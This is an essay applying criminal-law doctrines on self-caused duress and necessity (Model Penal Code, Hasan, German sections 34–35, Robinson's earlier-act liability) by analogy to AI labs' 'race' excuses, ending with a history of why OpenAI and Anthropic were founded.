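The first driver was negligent rather than reckless, so he keeps the defense to robbery under the Code. English law denies it to him, just as it does to a driver who understood the danger and took the job anyway. He would also lose it in the several American federal courts that deny duress to negligent defendants.

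The second driver's position under the Code depends on what "duress" means. If it means coercion to commit an offense, he was not reckless about that. But the judges in *Williams* held Marvin Williams's dealings with a drug ring against him despite a similar gap.

Another difference is that the Code removes the defense only if coercion was probable, while under *Hasan* a foreseeable risk is enough. A driver who knew there was a small chance of threats could keep the defense under the Code but lose it in England.

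### A founder who should have seen the race

Suppose a founder starts an AI lab to make the technology safer and never considers that rivals may respond by moving faster, though a reasonable person with the same information would have. Years later, the lab cuts back on safety testing and cites the race as an excuse. If *Hasan* applies by analogy, the founder loses his duress-like excuse completely, but under the Code he would usually keep it.

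The difference matters because it is hard to prove what founders were thinking when they started a company. Under the English standard, a critic could rely on what anyone in their position could have read or worked out, which would make the survival version of the race excuse much easier to defeat.

The rule on "any compulsion" does not carry over so well to AI labs. All founders expect rivals to put pressure on their prices, hiring and deadlines. If foresight of any pressure were enough to defeat the excuse, no founder could plead competition, however extraordinary the pressure became. Lord Bingham's reason for the rule does not fit either. A gang leader gives orders to someone who has submitted to him, but a lab's competitors give it no orders and may want it to fail. Smith's distinction makes more sense here, because it can separate ordinary commercial pressure from pressure to take catastrophic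 risks. A fair version of the English test would depend on whether the founder should have foreseen the second kind.

The labs' more basic objection is that *Hasan* is about people who associate with criminals. Founding a company is lawful, and governments and the public often praise it. The law has good reason to discourage people from working for men like Sullivan, but no general reason to discourage them from starting technology companies. Dyson's remark in *Ali* does not answer this objection, because he still required a foreseeable risk of violent threats, and few lawful businesses involve one.

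This objection defeats the policy argument for the rule, but not the idea that people should notice obvious dangers before they act, which applies well outside the criminal world. We blame drivers who fail to look where they are going, even though driving is lawful and useful. But the critic has to prove more when the activity is lawful. A man who goes to work for a violent drug dealer has already made a blameworthy choice, so it is enough to add that he should have expected threats. Founding a lab is not blameworthy in itself, so the critic must show both that a reasonable founder would have foreseen a dangerous race and that the founder had no good enough reason to go ahead. Without the second requirement, the founder would be in the position of Baroness Hale's battered wife, who loses an excuse because of something that was foreseeable but not her fault.

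Some lawful work predictably exposes people to coercion. Hasan's lawyer pointed out that barristers associate with criminals to defend them. Gleeson was a prison officer, working among prisoners who had an obvious use for a compliant one. The prosecution argued that a prison officer should withstand threats better than most people, which is different from arguing that he lost the defense by taking the job. The natural explanation is that somebody has to guard prisons, and we do not want to punish people for agreeing to do it. A founder who foresaw the race, or should have, could claim the same protection if the world needed another careful lab in roughly the way it needs prison officers.

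## How do German law and other civil codes treat a self-caused danger?

English judges have said little about people whose lawful work puts them in danger. The *German Criminal Code* covers these workers in the same sentence as people who cause their own predicament, and treats the workers more harshly.

### Justifying and excusing necessity

German judges decide first whether the defendant's conduct fits the definition of an offense, then whether it was wrongful, and then whether he was to blame for it. Schuster (2023) explains in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* that the German criminal code has one necessity defense that removes wrongfulness and another that removes blame.

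Section 34 of the German Criminal Code makes an act lawful if it is done to avert a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honor, property or any other legal interest, and nothing else would avert it. The interest saved must substantially outweigh the interest harmed, whereas the Model Penal Code requires only that the harm avoided be greater than the harm done. The act must also be an "adequate means" of averting the danger.

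Section 35 excuses the person but does not justify the act. The danger must threaten the life, limb or liberty of the person who acts, a relative or someone close to him, but he need not choose the lesser evil. In an ancient example that German textbooks still use, two shipwrecked men reach a plank that can hold only one, and one kills the other to get it. The killer acts wrongfully, since one life does not outweigh another, but section 35 can excuse him.

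A railway switchman who saves a full passenger train by diverting a runaway freight train into a few track workers has no defense under section 34, which does not let him add up lives, or under section 35, which does not cover rescuing strangers. Schuster reports that most scholars would give him an unwritten excuse, though its conditions remain unclear. The prevention version of the race excuse has the same problem if a lab endangers some people's lives to save more. The lab could reply that everyone it endangers is already in danger, and a minority of German scholars would accept a similar argument for killing people who had no chance of rescue.

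Threats come under the same two sections, because Germany has no separate defense of duress. *Der Fall des Monats im Strafrecht* (Nienaber and Spies, 2024) discusses a 2023 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, with the facts slightly changed for teaching. In a workers' hostel, a man threatened to beat a fellow resident unless he knelt on a third man and held him down for a photograph. The resident obeyed, knowing that worse violence would follow. The trial court excused him, but the Federal Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It held that the graver the harm someone does under pressure, the harder he must look for another way out. The trial court had not considered whether the resident thought of asking someone else in the hostel for help or threatening to call the police.

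The federal judges also held that an excused act remains unlawful. The man on the floor could therefore lawfully have fought back in self-defense, which he could not have done against a justified act. The man who held him down may also have had a duty to save him after later finding him badly hurt.

This distinction makes the prevention version a strong claim. If a lab is justified, the people it puts at risk have to put up with what it does, whereas everyone else remains free to resist if competitive pressure merely excuses the lab.

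### What it means to have caused the danger

Under the second sentence of section 35(1), the excuse fails to the extent that the person "could be expected, under the circumstances, to accept the danger". The code gives two examples: he caused the danger, or he had a special legal relationship that required him to face it. Causing the danger is a reason to expect someone to accept it, but judges must still decide whether that person could be expected to do so.

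If a defendant caused the danger, German judges may reduce his sentence under section 49(1). Life imprisonment becomes a term of at least three years, and a range of one to fifteen years becomes three months to eleven years and three months. This optional reduction gives judges a formal option between a full excuse and full punishment, which the Model Penal Code's duress rule lacks. The German code rules out the reduction for someone whose legal relationship required him to accept the danger.

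Most German writers reject a literal reading of "caused", which would cover even a careful sailor who sets out in fine weather and meets a freak storm, since he would have been safe at home. Hefendehl explains in his Freiburg lecture notes, *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, that they reject it because causation alone has no bearing on guilt. Robinson objects to Colorado's choice-of-evils rule on the same ground. In the standard German example, a sailor recklessly sets out on a dangerous trip without a life jacket. When the boat capsizes, he may not save himself by tearing the jacket off his companion.

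Writers agree that a person's fault in causing the danger matters but disagree about how to define it. *Übersicht*, by Kunovic, Wache and Degen, gives two definitions. Under the first, a person causes the danger if he intentionally or negligently brings about the conflict. Under the second, he causes it only if he went into danger without sufficient reason when this could foreseeably lead to an emergency. Jura Online's study guide, *Prüfungsschema*, similarly requires a breach of duty that foreseeably produced the emergency.

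The two readings usually lead to the same result, but they could differ over a sailor who goes out in a storm to rescue a swimmer. He knowingly causes his own danger, but for an excellent reason. The second reading covers his case more directly, and it also allows the labs' best answer, that they had sufficient reason to enter the race.

Hefendehl adds that the person must have been able to foresee both the predicament and the need to interfere with someone else's interests. This helps with Robinson's example of the camper's muffler, where it was unclear which result the camper had to be reckless about. It is also more favorable to defendants than *Hasan*, under which foresight of any compulsion is enough. On Hefendehl's view, a founder who could foresee only a struggle for customers would not count as having caused a predicament in which he had to endanger the public.

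### Self-caused danger under section 34

Section 34 has no clause about people who cause the danger themselves. Heinrich (2025), in teaching notes from Tübingen, states that a danger qualifies under the section even if the person is to blame for it. But fault can still matter when deciding whether an act is an adequate means. A checklist from Universität Trier includes being to blame for the emergency among the reasons an act may not be. Some writers, however, give the adequate means requirement no role separate from the weighing of interests.

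Suppose that the camper's fire threatens both his own cabin and a town, and he wants to burn a neighbor's field as a firebreak. His recklessness is a good reason to give less weight to his cabin, but not to the town, because the townspeople did nothing wrong. German law resolves some property cases of this kind through section 228 of the Civil Code, which LawEuro reproduces in English. A person may destroy another's property to ward off a danger that the property poses, but must pay damages if he caused the danger.

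The case is harder when someone creates the emergency on purpose. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, mention a person who starts a forest fire so he can claim a justification for burning someone else's land. Whether he should lose the justification for burning the land or be held responsible for starting the fire is part of a wider dispute about which act deserves the blame.

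A lab that pleads prevention would find section 34 hard to satisfy even if its founders were blameless. Under the Trier checklist, personal interests rank above economic ones, and more restraint is required when the chance of a successful rescue is small. So the lab would need to show that its work has a real prospect of making the world safer, and that it could not achieve this in a less dangerous way.

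### Other codes

Article 18 of the Swiss code, as given in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), does not mention self-caused danger. A person commits no offense if he could not reasonably be expected to give up the endangered interest, and otherwise he receives a reduced penalty. Fault for the danger would presumably affect what can be expected of him. The provision also covers property and other interests of high value, so a company's commercial position might qualify.

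Section 10 of the Austrian code denies the excuse to a person who knowingly exposed himself to the danger without a reason that the law recognizes. This makes it closer to American and English duress law than it appears in *Exculpatory Necessity*, a guide by the Austrian law firm Harlander & Partner, which describes the section as requiring that the danger was not self-inflicted. Article 54 of the Italian code excludes dangers that the person voluntarily caused, and article 20.5 of the Spanish code excludes situations that he intentionally provoked. Hardly any founder meant to provoke a dangerous race, so the Spanish rule would rarely count against a lab.

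Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers threats of death or serious bodily harm. The threat must come from other people or from "other circumstances beyond that person's control". Ambos, in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, calls this provision a mixture of duress and necessity.

A person can cause a danger without being able to control it, as when the camper starts a fire and then cannot stop it. The drafters did not specify when the person must lack control. A lab that helped start a race it can no longer stop would meet this condition if only the moment of the crime counts, but it might not if earlier control counts too.

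| Provision | What counts against the person | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35 | Causing the danger, which most writers take to require fault or a breach of duty | No excuse, but the sentence may be lower |
| Germany, section 34 | No express rule; fault may affect the weighing or the adequacy of the act | Possibly no justification |
| Switzerland, article 18 | No express rule; what matters is whether he could be expected to give up the interest | Reduced penalty |
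| Austria, section 10 | Knowing exposure to the danger without a recognized reason | No excuse |
| Italy, article 54 | Voluntarily causing the danger | No defense |
| Spain, article 20.5 | Intentionally provoking the situation | No full defense |
| Rome Statute, article 31(1)(d) | Circumstances within his control | No defense |

### Causing a danger and exposing oneself to it

American and English law deny the duress defense to a person who exposed himself to the danger, whereas the test under the German, Italian and Spanish provisions is whether he caused or provoked it.

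Two decisions that Ambos describes show the difference. In the trial of directors of the chemical company IG Farben after the Second World War, an American tribunal held that a defendant cannot plead necessity because of an order if he was himself responsible for its existence. Such a defendant helped create the pressure. Paul Touvier, who served in the French militia that collaborated with the Nazis, argued that he had reduced the number of Jews killed in a massacre from thirty to seven. France's highest criminal court rejected his plea, partly because he had freely joined a militia whose members were known to have to satisfy Nazi demands. He had exposed himself to pressure that existed without him. (The court also found that he had acted without any outside pressure.)

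In Germany the two ideas overlap, because a person who walks into an existing danger can in one sense cause the threat to himself. The reckless sailor did not make the wind or the waves, but he caused his own danger by sailing into them. However, a person doesn't cause a threat to anyone else just by going near a danger.

A lab that joins the race late and doesn't make any rival go faster has exposed itself to the race without causing it. As under the Model Penal Code, this exposure counts against only the survival version of the lab's excuse. A German lawyer could say that the lab caused its own predicament, as the sailor did, but did not cause the danger that a careless rival poses to the public.

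If a man carelessly puts his daughter in danger and then commits an offense to save her, the wording of Section 35 suggests that he loses the excuse. Hefendehl reports that most writers would still let him keep it, because wanting to repair his mistake puts him under even more pressure, and because his daughter should not suffer for that mistake.

A lab that helped create the AI race might use the same argument, but the argument is weaker in that case. The father's offense harms someone else to protect his daughter, whereas a lab's dangerous work threatens the same public it hopes to protect, and that public would suffer a second time for the lab's mistake if the work went wrong.

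### Can a lab be expected to bear commercial loss?

Read literally, section 35 does not cover a threat to a company's revenue or market position, because it applies only to dangers to life, limb or liberty. Hefendehl explains that this list is closed and that judges may not extend it by analogy. But the section's rule on special legal relationships can still help judge how much loss a lab should accept.

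The duty to accept danger applies to soldiers, police officers, firefighters and others whose work includes protecting the public. A firefighter who refuses a mission because smoke might damage her health has no automatic excuse. She took the job freely, knowing it would involve such dangers, and other people rely on her. Mountain guides must accept the usual dangers of the mountains, but not the extra danger created when hikers lie about their experience, and nobody has to accept certain or very probable death.

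Announcing that it cares about safety does not put a lab in a special legal relationship, but the reasons for the firefighter's duty apply quite well to a lab that presents itself as the careful developer. Its founders chose that role, and the lab invites governments, customers and employees to rely on its care. Losing sales to less careful competitors is also a typical risk of being careful, much as smoke is a typical risk of fighting fires. If we expect firefighters to risk their health, we can expect such a lab to accept lower revenue and later releases.

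The lab's strongest reply is that heavy losses could put it out of business, leaving it unable to protect the public. But a company's closure is not comparable to a person's death, because its employees can find other work and its investors knew that they could lose their money. The loss that matters would be whatever protection the lab gave the public, so the reply becomes the prevention argument and must meet the stricter conditions of section 34.

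Section 35 does not excuse anyone for endangering other people to save money, so a lab's promise to be careful makes little difference when the lab faces only commercial losses. In those cases, the law hardly demands more of a lab that made the promise than of one that promised nothing, which might otherwise seem unfair.

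## Should the excuse be lost, or the earlier act blamed instead?

Most of the rules described so far take away some or all of a person's defense if he is to blame for his predicament. Some legal theorists think this blames him for the wrong act, and would instead let him keep the defense but hold him responsible for getting into the predicament.

A New York case from 1956 shows the difference. A driver named Decina had an epileptic seizure, and his car killed four girls. Finkelstein and Katz report that the court found him guilty because he knew he was prone to seizures. When he started driving (T1), he was awake and knew the danger, but during the seizure (T2) he was unconscious and could do nothing.

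German lawyers discuss such cases under the Latin label *actio libera in causa*, roughly "an act free in its cause". The person is not free when he causes the harm, but he was free when he put himself in that state. The label first covered people who made themselves incapable of criminal responsibility, typically by getting drunk in order to commit a crime. Theorists now use it for all kinds of defenses that people create for themselves.

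Under forfeiture, prior fault removes the defense, so we judge the act at T2 as if there had been no pressure. Under earlier-act liability, the person keeps his defense for the act at T2 but answers for what he did at T1, according to what he intended, foresaw or should have foreseen at that time. Forfeiture fits Decina badly, because we would have to treat an unconscious driver as if he were in control of the car. The choice is harder when the person at T2 knows what he is doing, as the staff of an AI lab do.

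### Robinson's proposal

Robinson worked out a detailed version of earlier-act liability in 1985. It has four steps.

1. Let the person keep any defense he has for what he did at T2.
2. Ask whether something he did at T1 caused him to commit the later offense.
3. Ask what he thought at T1 about that later offense. If he intended it, convict him of the intentional crime. If he knew there was a risk of it, convict him of a crime of recklessness, and if he only should have known, of a crime of negligence.
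4. Let him plead any defense he had for what he did at T1.

The third step is about the later offense, and being at fault for the predicament is not enough. Robinson imagines a man who always beats his wife after drinking with his friends. One night he drinks heavily because he wants the beating to kill her. It does, although by then he is too drunk to know that it might. A second man drinks just as much without suspecting that he might hurt anyone, and also kills his wife. The Model Penal Code would convict both men of manslaughter, because it treats a drunk person as aware of any risk he would have noticed sober. Robinson would convict the first man of murder and the second of negligent homicide at most.

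He objects to forfeiture mainly because it often ignores such differences. Under New York's rule, the careless camper who burns a field to save a town is guilty of intentional arson, and so is a man who started the fire because he wanted to burn that field. The camper meant to burn the field, but only because by then that was the right thing to do.

Robinson also argues that forfeiture discourages people from putting things right. Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, doubts this, because someone who has endangered a town already has a strong reason to save it, since he may have to answer for the deaths if he doesn't. Christopher finds a better argument in how forfeiture affects other people. If burning the field is unjustified, its owner may lawfully stop the one act that would save the town, and a neighbor who helps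 may be doing wrong too. Robinson also points out that it would be strange if two people burned the same field side by side and only one of them acted rightly.

Robinson argues that, for excuses, the pressure on a person at T2 is the same however it arose. If a threat is so severe that we could not fairly blame an innocent person for giving in, someone who foolishly exposed himself to it was no better able to resist.

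Robinson conceded that his proposal would be hard to use in court. Jurors can often work out what a person intended from what he did. A man who fires at someone's chest, for example, probably means to kill him. But jurors can tell little from a man opening a bottle about what he expects to do four hours later. The drafters of the Model Penal Code had rejected a similar rule for drunkenness partly for this reason. Robinson considered making defendants prove that they had not foreseen the offense, but the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A new offense of "dangerous intoxication" might avoid that requirement but confuse jurors. He concluded that American law was stuck with rules that are "either unjust or unworkable".

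Only part of this difficulty applies to a critic of an AI lab, because the critic doesn't have to instruct a jury or satisfy a constitution. The critic still needs evidence of what the founders foresaw when they started.

### Is there a puzzle at all?

The legal theorist Larry Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks the problem disappears once we judge each act separately. In his main example, Alice wants to flood Ben's farm. She blows up a dam upriver, and the water will now destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm. She is right to divert it, and Alexander thinks she arguably has a duty to, because she put the town in danger. But after diverting it, she is still guilty of blowing up the dam in order to flood the farm.

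He treats duress the same way. Frank wants to kill Frida and knows that the Mob wants her dead too. He visits its headquarters hoping that someone will threaten to kill him unless he kills her, and someone does. Frank has an excuse for the killing at T2, but he is guilty of intentional homicide because of his visit at T1.

Finkelstein and Katz think blaming the earlier act raises problems of its own. Suppose a man has himself hypnotized so that he will commit a burglary, which means entering a building in order to commit a crime there. He was responsible for his actions when he visited the hypnotist, but he was not yet entering the building, and he was no longer responsible when he did enter it. He therefore did not commit burglary at either time. Causation is also a problem, because a man who gets drunk in order to kill still moves voluntarily when drunk, and lawyers often treat a later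 voluntary act as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. And if getting drunk is the criminal act, he seems to have committed attempted murder before he leaves the bar, even if he then changes his mind and goes home.

Finkelstein and Katz are inclined to accept a form of forfeiture proposed by the German theorist Joachim Hruschka. On his view, people have a duty not to break the law and a second duty not to put themselves where they may have to break it. Someone who breaches the second duty cannot rely on the resulting defense. They connect this with the general idea that the moral character of a whole plan carries over to its parts. Killing in self-defense is normally permissible, but it becomes wrong as part of a plan to create an excuse for killing. Finkelstein and Katz accept some limit of proportion, so a man who starves himself in order to claim he had to steal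 a loaf of bread should perhaps keep his defense.

The burglary objection matters less outside a courtroom, because we can blame the man for arranging a burglary without deciding whether he "entered" anything at the hypnotist's. The objection about causation matters more for AI labs. Decina made no choices once the seizure began, but a lab and its rivals make thousands between the lab's founding and today's training run. It would be odd to blame only the founding and none of the decisions since.

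The idea about plans may also help the labs. Finkelstein and Katz think it works in both directions, so a good plan can justify an act that would be wrong on its own. Their example is a property owner who sincerely threatens deadly force to deter thieves and then has to carry out the threat. A founder could similarly argue that joining the race to make it safer was a good plan, and that the plan sometimes requires a dangerous training run. The limit of proportion would apply here too, so the plan as a whole, including its worst runs, would have to be worth the risk.

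Christopher found a gap in this approach. Suppose the owner expects his threat to deter the thief but hopes that it will provoke an attack, so that he can kill in self-defense. The killing is then part of both a good plan and a bad one, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. Christopher accepts that such cases are unusual in criminal law. They are probably common among AI founders, who may want both to make AI safer and to win the race.

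### A taunt and a killing

Suppose Max hates Sam, who has a violent temper. Max insults him until Sam comes at him with a knife, and then shoots him dead, as he had planned. The insults give Sam no right to attack, so when Max shoots at T2, he is defending himself against an unlawful attack.

Now suppose Max says the same words in an ordinary quarrel. He has no plan and doesn't expect a fight, although anyone who knew Sam would have seen that Sam might attack with a deadly weapon. An intermediate case is one where Max sees that Sam might attack, doesn't want him to, and carries on anyway.

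| What Max thought when he taunted Sam | Forfeiture for any fault | Forfeiture only for those who planned it | Robinson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| He planned to kill Sam | Murder | Murder | Murder |
| He knew that he might have to kill Sam | Murder | No crime | Reckless homicide |
| He should have known, but did not | Murder | No crime | Negligent homicide |

The first kind of forfeiture makes the careless Max a murderer, because he meant to shoot Sam and has no defense left. Some states soften this by reducing the crime to manslaughter, but Robinson objects that they reduce it equally for the reckless and the negligent. Many others take the second approach and deny self-defense only to people who provoke an attack as a pretext for hurting the attacker. That spares the careless Max but also acquits the reckless one. In most of those states, the rule can also be too harsh. If Max had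 wanted only a pretext for a fistfight and Sam pulled a knife, Max would lose his defense to murder. Robinson's proposal follows the differences in fault much more closely.

The planned killing is harder for Robinson to explain. Insulting Sam was lawful, killing him in self-defense was lawful, and Max intended to kill him only in self-defense. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, asks how these facts can add up to a crime. Max seems to become guilty by trying to make sure he is innocent. Finkelstein and Katz similarly argue that if killing Sam was permissible, Max only brought about a permissible killing at T1, so judging each act separately ought to acquit him.

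Robinson answers that an intention can turn a lawful act into a crime. Carrying tools is lawful, but carrying them in order to break into a house can be attempted burglary. He also says that we should measure the harm from T1. Before Max spoke, nobody needed to die. Max created the need to kill Sam because he wanted Sam dead. This seems right as a moral judgment, even if it would be hard to fit into a criminal code.

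Christopher thinks the law can solve the puzzle by treating Max's plan as a conditional intention to kill Sam if Sam attacks. But he argues that people who contrive defenses to many other offenses would still escape conviction under earlier-act liability, and that it is better simply to deny them the defense. This is a strong argument about schemers, but it does less to justify forfeiture for careless people, because they contrived nothing.

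Alexander is less sure that Max did anything seriously wrong at T1. He thinks people like Max keep their right of self-defense, though his co-author Kimberly Ferzan seems to disagree. He also thinks a bystander could rightly shoot Sam if Max's gun jammed. Max may be to blame for hoping Sam would attack, but less so than a man who tries to kill someone over an insult. So two theorists who both separate T1 from T2 disagree about whether the same taunt amounts to murder. Separating the acts helps organize the question, but we still have to decide how bad the earlier act was.

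The answer changes if Max deceives Sam. Suppose Max points a realistic toy gun at Sam, Sam draws a real one to protect himself, and Max shoots first. On Christopher's reading, Robinson would have to call Max's shot justified, so a bystander who knew everything could defend Max but not Sam. Alexander avoids this terrible result by holding that Max is at most excused, because Sam has done nothing wrong. An excuse doesn't make the shooting right, so the bystander may protect Sam. The objection therefore doesn't defeat earlier-act liability, provided that we check whether the act at T2 was justified before we move the blame to T1.

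### DeGirolami's compromise

DeGirolami defends a weaker form of forfeiture for choice of evils. He adapts a Massachusetts case in which he represented the prosecution on appeal. Joe and Jane come home after a night of drinking, and Jane suffers a serious head wound. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, but Joe says he accidentally bumped into her and she fell. He can't find a phone and a neighbor can't help, so he drives her to the hospital while he is drunk. Prosecutors charge him with assault and drunk driving, and he pleads necessity to the driving charge.

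Robinson would accept the plea and, if Joe did the stabbing, punish him for that. DeGirolami objects that calling an act justified means the person deserves no punishment for it, and he doubts that we should say this when a man rescues a woman from his own attack. DeGirolami would presume that the defense is unavailable to someone who purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency. The defendant could overcome this presumption by producing some evidence that he committed no such crime, that it did not directly cause the emergency, or that the evil he avoided "clearly and substantially outweighed" the one he chose. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was unjustified.

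He also accuses Robinson of inconsistency, because if burning a field to save a town is right whatever the person was thinking, it shouldn't matter that the person started the fire in order to burn the field. Robinson's point about measuring the harm from T1 answers most of this objection, because the schemer had no justification for causing the field to burn when he started the fire. We can also refuse to praise Joe without saying that he should have let Jane bleed to death, since he did something terrible and then did the right thing.

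The two views may give similar results in practice. A jury could easily find that saving Jane's life clearly outweighed the danger of a short drunk drive, and then Joe would keep his defense on DeGirolami's view too. The results would differ in closer cases, where the evil avoided is only slightly greater or hard to estimate.

### What should a lab do today?

To apply the two approaches to a lab by analogy, let T1 be its founding and T2 a dangerous training run today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab holds back, a careless rival will train a similar model, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab goes first, the rival will give up.

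Under earlier-act liability, the lab should go ahead, because a 2 percent risk is better than a 5 percent risk. Its founders are still to blame if they were reckless to start the lab. Under forfeiture, we judge the run as if no rival existed. Hardly anything could justify a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, so the lab should hold back. But the rival does exist, so holding back would expose the public to the higher risk because of a mistake the founders made years ago.

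Supporters of forfeiture could reply that it is a rule about blame, not about what to do, so the lab should go ahead and then accept full blame for the run. But it seems unfair to blame people fully for doing what we think they should have done. A better reply is that forfeiture might deter others from entering the race, since they would know they could not use the race as an excuse later. Robinson accepts that denying the defense might dissuade some schemers. But blaming people directly for founding a lab should have much the same effect, without implying that existing labs should make things worse.

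The prevention version of the race excuse therefore does much better under earlier-act liability, but only if the facts support it. In the example, it works only if the rival gives up. If the rival trains its model anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7 percent. The lab would then have made things worse, so it would have to stop under earlier-act liability too.

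DeGirolami's compromise would be stricter if we extended it from crimes to moral wrongs. Read literally, its presumption applies only to people who caused the emergency by committing a crime, so it would never count against a lawfully founded lab. Under the extended version, a recklessly founded lab would have to point to a danger that clearly and substantially outweighed the danger of its own run. Estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain that a small difference between the two would rarely be enough. This requirement seems reasonable for people who helped cause the problem and have a stake in the answer.

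The two approaches give the same advice for the survival version. That version can at most excuse the run, so a lab whose only reason is that it would otherwise lose its place should hold back, whoever started the race. The approaches differ only about blame if the lab gives in. Under forfeiture, the lab is fully to blame for the run. Under earlier-act liability, the founders answer for what they foresaw. A founder who expected competition to push the lab into neglecting safety was reckless about today's run, while one who expected only a hard fight for customers was not. Neither founder is like Frank, who went looking for a threat.

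Earlier-act liability could be too generous here. Robinson's argument for keeping an excuse is strongest when the person at T2 has little or no power to do otherwise. Frank faced a death threat, whereas the leaders of a lab may have months to plan a training run, and they can take advice and change their minds. Commercial pressure may make refusing harder, but the decision is still theirs. Most of the blame for a run justified only by survival should therefore stay with the people who decide on it.

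Under earlier-act liability, a lab also cannot defend its decision to enter the race by pointing to the good it does now. Alice saved the town by diverting the river, but that was no defense to blowing up the dam. Similarly, a lab's founders may have been wrong to enter the race even if the lab is right that staying in now makes the world safer. The labs' best answer is that entering was justified, which is a question for Robinson's fourth step. That depends on what the founders had reason to believe at T1, not on how things turned out.

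The earlier act (T1) can also be something the lab did after its founding. Suppose a lab releases a powerful model this year, knowing that its rivals will speed up in response, and next year cites their speed as its reason for another dangerous run. This year's release is part of the prior fault, even if the founding was blameless. So when a lab decides whether a run is the lesser evil, it has to count the pressure the run will put on everyone else, including its own future staff.

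## Why were the leading AI labs founded, and did they add to the race?

To use prior fault against the labs, a critic has to show that they helped create the race or at least chose to enter it. The choice is easy to show, since nobody forced the founders to start AI companies. Showing that the labs made the race worse is harder. The founders' reasons are a good place to start, because several of them set up a lab in response to someone else's.

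### OpenAI as an answer to Google

DeepMind is the exception because its founders had no obvious rival to counter. When they set out to build general-purpose AI in 2010, few others were openly trying. Google bought the company in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* suggests that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason OpenAI was founded in 2015.

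The founders' emails support this. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* collects emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, along with some that OpenAI published itself. Each side had reasons to pick messages that helped its case, so the collection is not a full record. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

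The prevention version of the race excuse is older than OpenAI. Altman didn't explain what Google would do wrong, but Musk was more specific in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that they shared his worry that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They raised this to object to Musk's terms for a new for-profit company, which they thought could make him the dictator instead.

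The published emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted anything of the kind. Musk has since said, in an interview that a reader quotes beneath the archive, that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. This reason is better than his earlier one, though it rests on late-night conversations between friends. Since the Model Penal Code also counts carelessness in judging an emergency, it matters how carefully the founders assessed the danger before acting.

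OpenAI's founders named no rival in public. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces their launch statement, which promised that a lab with no need to make money would spread AI "as broadly and evenly" as was safe. Brockman had told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and collaborate widely. But on launch day, Musk told the staff they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organizations they knew well.

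OpenAI's aim of countering Google also determined how big it had to be. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook was spending. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google", and by the end of that year he thought it needed billions a year. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped its investors' returns. When Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, the company's lawyers argued that restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge dismissed the suit because Musk had filed it too late, and the jury never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against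 OpenAI* (2026).

The lawyers' argument is a version of the race excuse that appeals to survival, and OpenAI clearly brought the pressure on itself. It needed a budget close to Google's because its founders had decided to be a counterweight to Google. A small group doing safety research would not have needed that much money.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to Altman, according to a Reuters report published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports Musk's claim that Amodei's group left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, but Musk is not a neutral source.

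Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more general reason for the company's founding. The founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident it would go well. The software researcher Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, he objected that it did not discuss the incentives that would push the company to speed up, or how the company's actions would affect other labs. He also asked why anyone else would pay attention to safety work that Anthropic published.

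In his November 2026 essay, Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for the way a careful company lowers the risk from everyone's models, and he describes how it works in hiring. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

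The mechanism is plausible, and some evidence beyond Amodei's anecdotes supports it. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Labs can also copy each other's lower standards, and OpenAI's framework partly allows this.

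Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. In a footnote he says that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is behind. This weakens his case for leading. If Anthropic could pull standards up from second place, then the race to the top justifies being near the frontier much better than it justifies being ahead. To defend the lead, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence was worth the extra speed, and he offers no estimate of either. His reply is that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. (It has also delayed the training of its next model.)

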